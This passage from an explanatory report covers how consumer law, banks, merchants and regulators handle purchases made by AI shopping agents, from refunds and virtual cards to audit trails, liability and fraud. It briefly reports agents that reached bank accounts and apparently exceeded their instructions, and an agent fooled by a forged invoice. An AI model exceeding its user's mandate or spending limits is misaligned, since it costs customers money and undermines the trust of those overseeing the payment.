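Consumer law lets some buyers undo an agent's bad choice. Buyers in the EU and the UK can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. This right doesn't cover hotel bookings for specific dates, so a bad choice of hotel is harder to undo than a bad choice of camera. US federal law has no general equivalent, so American buyers often depend on the shop's own policy.

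### What banks and shops allow

Some banks avoid these questions by keeping agents out. In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). He cited security risks. Axios reported that some agents had reached accounts and seemed to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*).

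In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan was also blocking agents that shop with a card number supplied by the customer. According to PYMNTS, agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. A block protects customers from an agent with full access to their card, but it also prevents purchases that customers wanted and had set sensible limits on.

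A less drastic solution is a virtual card. Stripe gives an agent a card number that works only once, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that FIS, which processes payments for banks, favours separate cards for agents, with spending limits, lists of merchants and automatic expiry.

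Walmart's Agent Profiles, announced in October and due in November, will instead let customers set spending limits or require their approval before an agent completes a purchase. But like the caterer and the florist in the party example, Walmart can't count what the same agent spends elsewhere.

Merchants have their own reason to want clear permissions. Cross reports that the merchant bears the loss from a disputed agent purchase by default under the card networks' rules. The merchant can bear this loss even if consumer law would let the bank refuse a refund, because the networks' rules decide how banks and merchants share the loss once a bank accepts a dispute. A record of the customer's limits would help a merchant contest a false claim that the agent had overspent.

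### What the bank can see

A bank can see that an agent paid 70 dollars, but not that the customer asked it to spend at most 50. In *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (PYMNTS, 2026), six banks ask for a record that starts with the customer's request. In *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (PYMNTS, 2026), Troy Mann of FIS asks who gave the software permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

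A signed mandate could serve as part of this record, but sharing the full conversation would reveal much more. For example, someone might tell an agent about an illness before asking it to buy a medical device. The bank needs the limits to check the payment, and perhaps the original request if there is a dispute, but it doesn't need the diagnosis. The panel that PYMNTS covered also warned that an agent sent to buy one thing might be able to see or do far more in the customer's account than it needs to.

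One panelist, an enforcement lawyer from New York, wanted AI providers to cover the loss when an agent goes beyond what the customer asked. The companies best able to fix the software would then bear the cost. But they would also have a reason to interpret vague requests broadly and to keep records that favour them, so the customer would need an independent copy of the instructions. The proposal wouldn't cover losses from a wrong limit or a bad choice, because the agent would have stayed within its mandate.

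Providers may find it hard to argue that their software is responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own misleading answer. Cross says practitioners keep citing this case. But Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website, whereas a shopping agent acts for a customer, so the ruling could equally support holding the customer responsible.

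Consumer groups have generally pushed for more protection for people whom criminals trick into sending money. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, has long wanted Regulation E to cover them. That proposal predates shopping agents, and it would not by itself cover losses from an agent that misread its instructions.

### What regulators expect

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) explains that the FCA's November guidance focuses mainly on agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange loans or make investments. Companies must work out which of these activities need a licence. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for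 Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) raises a similar licensing question. It exempts some payments made through commercial agents, provided that the agent negotiates or concludes the deal for only the buyer or only the seller. A company whose software shops only for buyers might try to use this exemption, which is not available to a platform that acts for both sides.

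Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before the agent moves money, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026). These checks are close to an enforcement point. British regulators have so far put more emphasis on existing duties, and the main UK digital regulators said in a joint statement in October that the law already applies to agents. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) welcomes their approach but wants the government to write separate rules for agents that use public services, where mistakes can be harder to put right than a bad purchase.

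Existing law is least clear when a criminal deceives the agent rather than its user. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary* asks who should bear the loss then, and argues that regulation has yet to catch up. Britain's refund scheme covers bank transfers of up to £85,000 when someone deceives a consumer into paying. If a forged invoice fools only the agent, the bank could say that nobody deceived the consumer. The consumer could reply that they never agreed to pay the criminal, so the payment was unauthorised and the bank must refund it under the ordinary rules. The bank might answer that the consumer had authorised the agent to pay invoices. If the bank held a list of approved accounts, that answer would be much harder to defend, because the criminal's account wouldn't be on it.
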